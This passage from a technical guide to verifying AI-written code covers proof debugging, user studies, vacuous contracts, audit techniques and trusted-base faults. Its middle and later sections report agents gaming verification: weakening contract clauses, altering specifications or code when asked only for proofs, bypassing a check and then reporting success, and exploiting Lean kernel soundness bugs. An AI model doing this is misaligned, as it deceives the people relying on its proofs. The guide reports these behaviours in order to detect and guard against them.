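-- result is 0, so "for every c: a[c] <= result" is false
```

A programmer can step through this test in a debugger and watch the loop end before it examines the second element.

On 20 Eiffel programs, Proof2Test took less than half a second on average, and most of its tests violated the same clause that had made the proof fail. Shrinking a counterexample usually reduced its whole numbers by over 80%, and 108 of the 125 shrunken values were between −2 and 2.

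In a few cases, the generated test passed. In those cases the program usually did what its programmer intended, but the specification was incomplete, as in the example with the deleted invariant. A passing test is therefore a reason to examine the annotations before changing the code. A failing test should stay in the project after the repair, to catch the fault if a later change reintroduces it.

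The technique also works on correct code. Huang and colleagues insert a condition that is always false into each branch of a program. The proof then fails at each condition, and the counterexample is an input that reaches that branch. For a typical small program, this produces tests for every reachable branch in about half a second, roughly 500 times faster than AutoTest. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes a tool that uses the same approach, so the method does not depend on Eiffel.

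A language model can also propose the counterexample. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) trains a model to respond to a failed Verus proof with a counterexample in terms of the source code, then a short explanation, then a repair. If the counterexample is an ordinary input, a programmer can easily check the model's diagnosis by running the code on it before accepting the repair.

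### The AutoProof debugging experiment

Many programmers will respond to a confusing proof failure by asking a chatbot. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meyer's research group, tested whether this helps. The researchers gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to repair nine Eiffel classes, each with one faulty function. Everyone used AutoProof, which checked each attempted repair against the contracts. Ten people could also consult GPT-4o mini. The other fifteen could not use AI, and nobody could search the web or run the code. The researchers assigned the groups at random and did not mention AI in the invitation.

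The faults came from verification tutorials, bug databases and Eiffel's own library. The researchers had planted several of them, and none were mistakes by a model. In the easiest task, an absolute-value function returned negative numbers unchanged. In the hardest, a binary search for the first occurrence of a value sometimes failed to narrow its range.

Participants with the model solved fewer tasks and submitted more incorrect repairs. The lowest, median and highest scores in their group were all below those in the other group. None of them solved the hardest task. They solved some of the easier tasks faster, but tended to spend a long time on tasks they never solved.

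Among people with less than five years of programming experience, those who had the model did much better than those who didn't. Among more experienced programmers, those without it did better, by a smaller but clear margin. People who knew Eiffel well also seemed to benefit from the model, perhaps because they could quickly recognise a bad suggestion. But these comparisons divide a group of ten into smaller groups, so they are only suggestive. Experienced programmers sent the model an average of 4.9 prompts, compared with 25 for the others.

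The screen recordings show how the model could do harm. It would suggest a plausible repair, AutoProof would reject it, and the participant would adjust the repair only to have it rejected again. Some participants went through several rounds of this, which the researchers call a "hallucination loop", without understanding why the proof failed. On the hardest task, one participant tried the model's suggestions in turn and gave up before reaching the correct one.

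The most successful participants gave the model both the code and AutoProof's output, and applied only the parts of its suggestions that made sense to them. Participants who told the model where they thought the fault was, for example in the contract, often misled it.

AutoProof helped by rejecting wrong repairs. Without it, a participant with only the model's explanation might have accepted the first plausible answer. But a rejection gave participants no guidance on what to try next, so the loops could continue. Every participant had AutoProof, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many wrong repairs would have been accepted without it.

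The sample was too small for detailed statistics. Four of the 14 people assigned to the AI group did not take part, while all 15 in the other group did. If those four were better programmers than the rest, their absence could explain part of the difference. Participants also knew that researchers would watch their recordings, and some may have wanted to show that they could manage without AI, although the researchers saw no evidence of this. The biggest limitation is the model, GPT-4o mini, which was small and cheap even in 2025 and is far weaker than the models programmers use now. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when suggestions are often wrong than of how often a current model's would be.

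### Studies with stronger models

A Portuguese experiment with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, had the opposite result. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), Carreira, Silva and colleagues gave 14 master's students two Dafny problems, one to solve with the model and one without, and 30 minutes for each. The average grade was 17.39 out of 20 with the model and 9.36 without it. All 14 students passed with the model, but only five did without it.

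The two experiments measured different things. In Carreira and colleagues' study, people graded the work and gave partial credit, so a solution could score well without passing the verifier. One student scored 19 for a solution that did not verify. Seven students got a fully verified solution from the model without much manual work when the contract was supplied, but only two did when they had to write the contract too. The students were also new to Dafny, and beginners were the group that gained in the AutoProof experiment.

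The five best students pasted the whole class into a prompt, and three of them asked about one method at a time. One of the weaker students kept telling the model to use lemmas when it was stuck, and got increasingly convoluted answers. Another student did not recognise a correct solution and asked the model to change it.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also found that an AI tool helped students. Seven people with six weeks of Dafny experience wrote missing contracts and invariants for six small programs. They succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks with the tool and did worse by hand.

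For experts, there are only individual accounts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes a specialist using Claude Code to formalise a research paper in Lean. The agent completed some large tasks at the first attempt, but it often got stuck on an error and repeated similar strategies. The specialist thought the work took longer than it would have by hand, mainly because of rare conceptual mistakes that caused no build error.

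Wesselink and colleagues had a much better experience with 2026 models. They obtained many of their proofs within hours or a few days, and by the end they mostly monitored progress, though they still had to step in occasionally. When the agent got stuck on one algorithm, a discussion led to the idea of drawing a graph of the dependencies between parts of the proof, and the agent made more progress by working from the bottom up. The study had no comparison group. The algorithms were also well known, so the models had probably seen them in training.

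No randomised study of programmers using a prover with a 2026 model seems to have appeared yet. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) studied people using AI coding assistants to formalise mathematics, not to verify programs.

### When to go back to the contract

Little evidence supports a fixed limit on repair attempts. In the AutoProof experiment, participants sent an average of 2.8 prompts for tasks they solved and 3.6 for tasks they didn't, a difference too small to suggest a cut-off. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 was still improving slightly in the tenth round of automatic repair.

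A better signal is whether each attempt reveals something new. If the same obligation fails after two or three edits and nobody can explain why, it makes sense to stop editing and look for an input or state that breaks it. Meyer's group similarly advises starting afresh instead of adjusting an answer that will not verify yet again. With an agent, a fresh start should include deleting the comments it wrote, because Galois's specialist found that the agent put its misunderstandings into comments and then relied on them in later attempts.

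The contract itself may be wrong if it rejects a correct output, if a test generated from the failed proof passes and the invariants seem complete, or if two clauses conflict. One of the nine AutoProof tasks had such a conflict. A clock class had an invariant that required the hour to be less than 24, but the function for setting the hour had a precondition that allowed 24. No code that sets the hour as requested can satisfy both. The right fix was to change the precondition, so a complete ban on changing contracts would have made the task impossible.

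But passing the prover does not show that a new contract is better. Proof2Fix, a repair tool based on Proof2Test, proposes changes to either the code or the contract and keeps those that pass the prover. Huang and colleagues ran it on 80 failed proofs. It found at least one repair that passed the prover for 66 of them (82.5%), but programmers approved at least one repair for only 30 (37.5%). The figures do not show how many of the unacceptable repairs changed the contract.

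Agents may also weaken a contract clause to make a proof pass. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of agents writing verified SPARK programs, describes an agent that bypassed a weak check and then reported success. Changes to the contract therefore need separate approval, even during a repair. Wesselink and colleagues' tools lock the contract and every definition it depends on, and accept a change only after the user explicitly confirms it.

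New assumptions, such as the `pragma Assume` that AdaCore lists among the options when no prover can complete a proof, need the same approval.

The person approving a change to a contract should see the input that prompted it and an output that the new contract would allow but the old one forbade. For example, a reviewer who is shown 0 as the largest of 0 and 1 can reject the change without reading the formula.

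## Judging what a passed proof establishes

A passed proof establishes that the code meets the contract in the file, provided that everything the proof assumes is true. If the contract requires too little or the proof assumes too much, the code can still be wrong. Dafny accepts all four of these functions:

```
// No postcondition
method LargestA(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{ r := 0; }

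// A postcondition that admits wrong answers
method FirstAndLast(a: seq<int>, t: int) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures |r| == 2
{ r := [7, 7]; }

// A precondition that no input meets
method LargestB(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  requires |a| < 1
  ensures forall c :: 0 <= c < |a| ==> a[c] <= r
{ r := 0; }

// An assumption left unproved
method LargestC(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
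  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall c :: 0 <= c < |a| ==> a[c] <= r
{
  r := 0;
  assume forall c :: 0 <= c < |a| ==> a[c] <= r;
}
```

`LargestA` has no postcondition, so Dafny proves nothing about its answer. Dafny still checks that the function finishes and never reads outside the list, but a body that just returns an arbitrary constant passes those checks.

Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, code and proof for `FirstAndLast`, which should return the positions of the first and last occurrence of `t` in a sorted list, or −1 twice if `t` does not occur. The model wrote a correct binary search that passed every test, but it proved only that the result contains two numbers, because its postcondition required nothing more. A program that always returned 7, 7 would meet the same contract.

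`LargestB` has a precondition that no list can meet, because no length is both greater than 0 and less than 1. A proof covers only permitted inputs, and there are none here, so Dafny would accept any body. Verifying a caller would expose the mistake, because Dafny could never prove that the call meets the precondition, but unverified code could call the function without any warning.

`LargestC` has a useful postcondition, but the `assume` line supplies the very fact that the function was supposed to establish.

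### Three measures of a verified program

*Verified but Vacuous*, a paper from November 2026, argues that a single "verified" rate hides these differences, and replaces it with three measures.

The simplest is acceptance by the verifier, which all four functions above achieve.

Another is whether the proof refers to the stated specification. Some pipelines have a model write the specification in one file and the implementation in another. The specification file might define a predicate `MaxCorrect(a, r)`, which is true when r is the largest element of a. If the implementation has no clause such as `ensures MaxCorrect(a, r)`, the definition sits unused and the proof has nothing to do with it. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the implementation's postcondition clauses, and S the set of predicates and functions that the specification file defines. The implementation passes the reference check if

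$$n \ge 1 \;\wedge\; \exists i\;\exists p \in S:\; p \text{ occurs in } E_i$$

A program can check this in under ten milliseconds, because it only has to read the text.

The last measure is agreement with the requirement, meaning what the person asked for. No tool can check this directly, so the paper estimates it by running the code on hidden tests and the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

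To show that a verifier can accept a program that doesn't match the reference, the researchers rebuilt a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In it, a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny's compiler translates it into Python. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
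|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to a specification predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, the verifier had no postcondition to prove. Many of the programs were right anyway, but not because of the proof. Of the 1,625 accepted programs, 106 failed HumanEval's standard tests and 355 failed a stricter set.

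The researchers caution that the low rates do not show that the model is unable to write postconditions, because the rebuilt pipeline never asked for them. The example in its prompt had a bare function header and some test cases, which Dafny assumes to hold during the proof and checks only when the program runs, and the model imitated that example. The researchers also criticise the practice of summarising such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, not the pipeline itself.

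The reference check can also misjudge a contract. The clause `ensures r == 2 * x` completely specifies a doubling function but fails the check because it names no predicate. A clause that names a predicate defined as `true` passes, though it rules out nothing. The 5.3% is therefore a better indication than the 1.9% of how many HumanEval programs had anything proved about their results.

The researchers' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the reference check. Before they added this rule, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted failed the check, though that estimate is based on incomplete records. To find out whether enforcing the check is enough, they ran VCG on two collections of Rust problems and counted a program as verified only if every component passed.

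| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

Wrong contracts may not explain all of these failures. The translation from Dafny to Rust may have introduced a fault, a test may have been wrong, or the program may have been too slow. *AxDafny* reports that 89 of 127 verified programs failed contest tests, all because they exceeded the time or memory limit. However, people and models had reviewed those programs' contracts in advance, whereas VCG's agents wrote their own. *Verified but Vacuous* does not divide VCG's failures by cause, so the share due to wrong contracts is unknown.

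Of the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests for the LeetCode problems, only 535 (40.7%) also had a precondition and postcondition that passed the benchmark's checks. The other 59% had valid proofs, but their contracts failed those checks.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with other tools. The study collected 13,716 Verus files produced by five models using four workflows on 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed all three further checks on the contract. Workflows and models with higher acceptance rates did not consistently produce better contracts, so a team should not choose a tool by its acceptance rate.

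A reasonable audit of a passed proof starts with checks that take seconds and ends with the slowest, a person reading the specification.

### List what the proof assumes

The audit begins with a search for every construct that makes the verifier accept something without proof. *AxDafny*'s filter rejects four in Dafny: `assume`, `{:axiom}` (which marks a statement as true without proof), `{:verify false}` (which turns verification off for part of a program) and `{:extern}` (which trusts code written outside Dafny). Verus has an option, `--no-cheating`, that rejects `assume`, the similar `admit`, and two annotations that make Verus trust a function without checking its body. Some real programs need some of these constructs because they call unverified code, so someone has to justify each one the search finds.

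The contract and code should also match the versions that people approved. Xie and colleagues gave models a specification and a program and asked only for the proof. In 36% of GPT-5.5's failures and 29% of Opus 4.7's, the model had changed the specification or the code. *AxDafny*'s filter requires every original contract clause to appear in the new file. That stops an agent from deleting or weakening a clause, but the agent can still add one such as `requires |a| < 1`, which limits the proof to cases where `a` is empty. It is safer to check that the main function's contract is identical to the approved one.

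A quick search should also confirm that a postcondition exists. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) had six models write JML contracts for 782 existing Java methods, using 11 prompts, and also ran two older tools that do not use language models. The Java verifier accepted 14,936 of the results. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, including 1,888 with no contract at all, and another 5.6% came with altered code. About a third of the accepted results from two families of prompts lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6% from a third family.

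Text searches do not catch a definition that someone has made trivial, such as a `MaxCorrect` that is now always true. *AxDafny* uses a language model to look for such changes, though comparing the definitions with locked copies would be more reliable. None of these checks catches a contract that was weak from the start and has a valid proof.

### Check that the precondition can be met

A verifier can test for an impossible precondition. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove two statements about each contract:

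$$\forall x\; \neg P(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x, y\; Q(x, y)$$

If Verus proves the statement on the left, no input meets the precondition. If it proves the one on the right, every output meets the postcondition. In Dafny, the precondition check for `LargestB` would be:

```
lemma NoInputAllowed(a: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
  requires |a| < 1
  ensures false
{ }
```

Dafny proves that no input can meet the precondition, so the contract is faulty. If the proof attempt had failed, the precondition might still have been impossible to meet. Evaluating a precondition on one ordinary input gives better evidence that it can be met. For example, the list 3, 5 satisfies the original precondition of `largest`.

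Houdini, one of the older tools in Misu and colleagues' study, shows why this check matters. It generates many candidate clauses from templates and removes those that the verifier can refute. The verifier does not refute preconditions, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rates in the study, 94.2% on one collection of methods and 66.9% on the other. But in 90.7% of its accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests.

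It is worth trying several valid inputs, including unusual ones, because a precondition may admit some and exclude others. Misu and colleagues give the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this contract, shown here in simplified notation:

```
requires 'A' <= c <= 'z'
ensures  'a' <= c <= 'z'  ==>  'A' <= result <= 'Z'
```

The precondition admits every letter but excludes `+` and `~`, which the method handles correctly. A reviewer who tried only letters would not notice the exclusion. The postcondition has a separate fault that no check on the precondition can find. Given `b`, the method should return `B`, but the contract would also accept `Q`, and given `B` it would accept any output. The tests for total vacuity also miss this fault, because the postcondition does exclude some outputs.

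### Run the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe to test automatically whether a postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Verus normally removes contracts before a program runs, so Post2Exe translates the postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that can evaluate it on a given input and output. For example, a clause about every position in a list can become a loop over the list.

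VeriContest checks the contracts in its own benchmark against right and wrong outputs. The right outputs came from programs that the contest sites had accepted. To produce the wrong ones, a model wrote subtly broken versions of each program, a tool made small changes to the code, and a script altered right outputs directly, for instance by adding one to a number or reversing a list. The typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs.

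One contract this exposed was for the task in `FirstAndLast`. It had clauses for a result of −1 and results of zero or more, but none that excluded other negative numbers, so it accepted −9, −8. Adding two more clauses fixed it.

Post2Exe could translate 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found that 60 of them, or 7%, were incomplete, even though experts had already reviewed these contracts. It failed to translate the other 152 mainly because of clauses that range over unlimited values. The `sort` contract has such a clause, which compares the number of occurrences "for every value v". Restricting v to values that occur in either list would make the clause runnable without changing its meaning, because any other value occurs zero times in both. Harder problems tend to have more such clauses. Post2Exe failed to translate 5% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18% for hard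 ones.

*Spec-Harness* avoids translation. For each test, it discards the body of the method, fixes one input and one output, and has the verifier attempt two proofs, one that the contract accepts this pair and one that the contract rejects it. If the verifier completes neither, the test does not count. For both the precondition and the postcondition, the tool reports separate scores for wrongly rejecting good behaviour and wrongly accepting bad behaviour. This separation helps with the case-swapping contract, whose precondition needs weakening and whose postcondition needs strengthening.

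Misu and colleagues scored nearly all of the accepted contracts on five inputs per method, with up to five wrong outputs for each input. The postcondition accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs in 65.2% of the contracts, rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones in only 40.1%, and did both in 35.6%. These figures include the two older tools, and only one of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was from 2026. The models also wrote the contracts from finished code, which is the less reliable approach.

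A second experiment used current coding agents, with and without access to the scores as they worked. Each agent wrote contracts for two sets of 120 methods, and the researchers tested the contracts on inputs the agents had not seen. A contract counted as good if it verified and met the three-quarters standard for both right and wrong outputs.

| | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores | Good, without scores | Good, with scores |
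|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, easier set | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| Codex, harder set | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code, easier set | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| Claude Code, harder set | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |

Claude Code wrote more good contracts with the scores, although it verified far fewer contracts overall. Judged by acceptance alone, the feedback would have looked harmful. The number verified fell partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls per method. Of the four gains, only Claude Code's on the harder set was small enough to be due to chance.

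Tests on outputs can miss wrong answers that nobody thought to include. Wang and colleagues describe a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. If [3] is a shortest list in the collection, the contract would also accept [9], even though [9] is not in the collection. A tester who changed only the length of the answer would miss this fault. In their study, tests on inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of the remaining contracts equivalent to the reference. Some of the others may also have been equivalent, since those proofs can fail for other reasons.

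The scores also match human judgement only roughly. Two doctoral students rated 100 contracts as adequate or not, and Misu and colleagues' three-quarters standard matched their ratings on 67. The tool does not test whether a method leaves its other data unchanged, so it would not detect a missing `a = old a`.

The benchmarks take their correct outputs from trusted reference programs. A new function has no reference program, so someone has to work out a few correct outputs from the requirement.

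### Change the code and run the proof again

Mutation testing can reveal a weak contract without a list of right answers. A tool plants a small fault in the code and runs the verifier again with the same contract. If the proof still succeeds, the contract may be too weak.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, built such a tool for Dafny, with 40 kinds of change. Some came from mutation tools for other languages, and the rest from real bug fixes in public Dafny projects. Their main example returns the elements that two lists have in common. In simplified form, its postcondition is:

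```
ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
```

Deleting the `if` statement that adds elements to the result makes the function always return an empty list, yet Dafny still accepts it. The contract's `==>` clause only excludes elements that do not belong, so an empty list satisfies it. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` ("exactly when") fixes the contract by also requiring every element that belongs. The proof then needs another loop invariant.

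Amaral and colleagues made 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants. They then spent eight hours examining 284 mutants that had survived in functions with postconditions. Of these, 77 revealed weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were unclear. Those 77 mutants exposed just five weak specifications in 24 files, and four of the five were in programs that language models had written. One of the five, for inserting a value into a tree, required the result to be a valid tree but did not require it to contain the new value.

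Most of the reviewing time therefore goes on harmless changes. The number of mutants that fail can also make a contract look stronger than it is, because a proof may fail for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. Misu and colleagues examined a mutation score that other researchers use for Java contracts, and found that only 27% of detections happened because the postcondition excluded the mutant's behaviour. In 32%, the verifier ran out of time, and in 40% something else in the changed code failed to verify. For the case-swapping method, even an empty contract "detected" 9% of the mutants. The surviving mutants are more useful than the score, since each is a specific change that a reviewer can judge.

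Mutation also cannot reveal an error that the code and contract share. If the code and the postcondition for the rhombus task both had n + 1 in place of n − 1, almost any change to the formula in the code would break the proof, so the contract would look strong.

### Compare the code, the description and the contract

Finding a shared error requires something outside the code and contract, such as the original description in plain language. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, introduced a way to compare all three automatically. The verifier checks that the code meets the contract. A language model then makes five reconstructions and compares each with the original:

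| The model is given | It writes | How Clover compares the result with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Code | Runs both on five inputs |
| The description | Code | Runs both on five inputs |
| The description | A contract | Asks Dafny to prove the two equivalent |
| The contract | A description | Asks a language model |
| The code | A description | Asks a language model |

If the contract contains n + 1, a new contract written from the description should disagree with it, and the proof of equivalence will fail. A contract with no postcondition would also fail, because it gives a model too little information to reconstruct the code.

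Sun and colleagues tested Clover with GPT-4 on 60 correct, textbook-style Dafny programs. Clover accepted 45 when it ran each check once, and 52 (87%) when it allowed ten attempts at each check. They also made four faulty versions of each program, all of which Dafny accepted. Clover rejected all 240, even with ten attempts.

Writing a new contract from the description was the most effective reconstruction. It exposed every case where the researchers had weakened only the contract. When they had also weakened the description in the same way, ten attempts exposed half of the cases, and the comparisons with the code had to catch the rest. Clover also found mistakes in six of 33 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python.

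The method needs a description precise enough to determine one answer for every input, and many requests are not that precise. GPT-4 was also lenient when it compared two descriptions, and often overlooked missing information. More seriously, the same model may misread an ambiguous description the same way each time, and every check would then pass. Sun and colleagues left out the case where the code, contract and description share an error, which no consistency check can detect. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the model and the programs were so simple, but reconstructing a contract from the description is still an easy check to run with a newer model.

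### Have a person read the specification

Only a person who knows the requirement can settle whether the contract matches it. Xie and colleagues had at least two experts independently review each problem they had built with an agent's help. The reviews took about seven minutes per problem on average. Across all stages of checking, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correction.

The 60 incomplete postconditions that Post2Exe found show how much careful readers can miss. A second reader helps catch some errors that a single reader would let through. On the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate, the two reviewers at first disagreed about 21, and discussion revealed that 10 of those were incomplete. They also disagreed about 13 preconditions, all of which needed correction.

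These readers were experts with plenty of practice on similar problems, and most contracts were only about 26 lines long. A programmer new to Verus would probably miss more. Even published reference contracts are sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues picked 61 of their 762 references for closer review and found likely defects in 36 of them. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

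A reader should therefore see the results of the other checks along with the contract, especially any wrong output that it accepts and any mutant that survived. The reader should also read the definitions that the contract uses and pay particular attention to one-way implications. In a VeriContest problem about making burgers from a given number of tomato and cheese slices, the original contract stated that if the answer has two entries, a solution exists. It did not require two entries whenever a solution exists, so an empty answer always passed. The reviewers initially disagreed about this contract, then corrected it by changing `==>` to `<==>`, the same repair that the function for shared elements needed. For every `==>`, the reader can ask what the contract requires when the left side is false. If it requires nothing, someone has to decide whether that was intended.

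## Checking what the proof takes for granted

Even if a contract is right and its proof is valid, the program can still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false. These assumptions make up the trusted base. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, where a whole system can be secure as long as certain components behave as expected. The same reasoning applies to the correctness of verified software.

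The Dafny proof of `Largest` is about the text of the function. Before the function can run, Dafny's compiler has to translate that text into another language, such as Python. The Python interpreter then runs the translation on an operating system and a processor. A fault in any of these could make the program return 3 for the list 3, 5, and a fault in the verifier could have led it to accept an incorrect program.

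### The verifier

Designers of proof assistants try to keep the kernel, the part that checks proofs, small. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines.

Kernels still have faults. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) cites an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it highly unlikely that honest developers would prove something false by accidentally triggering such a bug, because the mistake would also have to escape inspection and testing. That argument is weaker for an agent that will try anything to finish a proof, or for a supplier who wants a false proof accepted.

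On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted the proof and listed no unproved axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in the kernel. Brossard used the same fault to prove that 0 = 1.

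An independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted Kumar's proof. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, nanoda did not have the kernel's fault, but the proof also exploited a different fault in nanoda.

AI models are finding more of these faults. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to discover another, and the August 2026 notes list two more that OpenAI's internal models found or exploited. Nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of those two but accepted a false proof based on the other. The August release also repaired a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, including the kernel. Someone could have used this fault to make the kernel accept a false statement on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. De Moura expects more of this, and wrote in a comment that Brossard quotes, "AIs are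 really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

The risk is still small for most teams, because exploiting these faults took specially constructed proofs. A second checker is worth running anyway, preferably one that shares no code with the first. Lean's slides from June 2026 list three checkers besides the official kernel. Brossard recommends checking existing proofs again after a kernel repair.

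### The compiler

A theorem about a program can be true of the program's logical definition while the compiled code behaves differently. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When extracting one byte from an enormous position far past the string's end, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that a program using this function never reveals more than one byte could therefore have been valid even though the compiled program revealed the whole string.

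Trail of Bits used a mismatch between Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a step in a proof. Trail of Bits proved with the ordinary evaluator that a slice was empty and with `native_decide` that it was not, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's `#print axioms` command shows when a proof relies on compiled code in this way, because it lists an extra axiom for each such step. A proof without `native_decide` does not depend on the compiler, but the running program still does.

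A verified compiler removes much of this risk. CompCert, a compiler for C, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves like the source, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. Monniaux and Boulmé examined what that proof assumes. Rocq translates most of CompCert into OCaml, the developers link in more OCaml that they wrote by hand, and the OCaml compiler builds the result. The proof also depends on accurate descriptions of the C language and of the processor's instructions.

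### lean-zip and the Lean runtime

The best-documented recent example of a fault beneath AI-generated code with proofs comes from lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used C compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, ran the project using Claude, with little human guidance. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) reports about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 accepted changes between February and April 2026.

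Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then proved theorems about the code, and began work on a faster version that it would prove equivalent. The main theorem, as de Moura gives it, concerns a function C that compresses data and a function D that decompresses it. For all data d and every compression level ℓ:

$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; D(C(d,\ell)) = d$$

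Decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under one gibibyte. De Moura attributes the size limit to the way Claude built the proof. CC prints a later theorem about the core algorithm, in which the caller can choose the limit.

The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't establish how the decompressor handles a damaged or hostile file from another source. It would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so the evidence that lean-zip follows the zlib format has to come from other theorems and from the tests.

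The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed lean-zip in April 2026, running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. He deleted the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. He also removed lean-zip's optional link to the C library, which left only Lean code to test.

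Claude set up 16 fuzzers overnight to test compression, decompression and the reading of several archive formats. It added tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib flaws. In 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, four inputs crashed the program, revealing two faults.

The more serious one was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime asked for n + 24 bytes of memory, using 64-bit arithmetic. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around:

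$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \;\equiv\; 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

Lean's runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this, as could a five-line Lean program unrelated to lean-zip. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault. According to Lean's release notes of 14 April 2026, a repair makes the read fail with an out-of-memory error. The developers also added overflow checks to other memory requests, so that similar mistakes will stop the program instead of corrupting its data.

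The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive reader. It took the size from the ZIP header and tried to read that many bytes without checking the number against the length of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. There were no theorems about the archive reader, even in the original project.

### Did the proof fail?

The proof did not protect people whose servers open files from strangers. A 156-byte file could crash the program or corrupt its memory, which is a problem for them whichever module is at fault. The proved code can also be affected. If a fault in the runtime overwrites data that this code depends on, the theorems no longer describe what it will do.

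On the opposing reading, proof worked wherever Claude had applied it. The proofs covered compression, decompression and checksums, and over a hundred million runs exposed no memory error in that code. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, called lean-zip "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

This second reading is right about the proved code, but the fuzzing supports it less than one might expect from the number of runs. The tools mostly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. A wrong output that caused no crash could have gone unnoticed, so the evidence that decompression restores the original data comes from the proof.

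7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* on the C library zlib lists a high-severity buffer overflow, an infinite loop and two leaks of uninitialised memory, among other faults. The tests of zlib and lean-zip used different methods, and the programs have different features, so the counts don't show which library is safer. They do suggest that lean-zip's users gained something from verification, although only part of what they were running was verified.

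The boundary between verified and unverified code was easy to misjudge. The blog post at first calls all the code left after the deletions, including the archive handling, "purely the verified code", and only later explains that the archive reader had no theorems.

### Libraries, networks and disks

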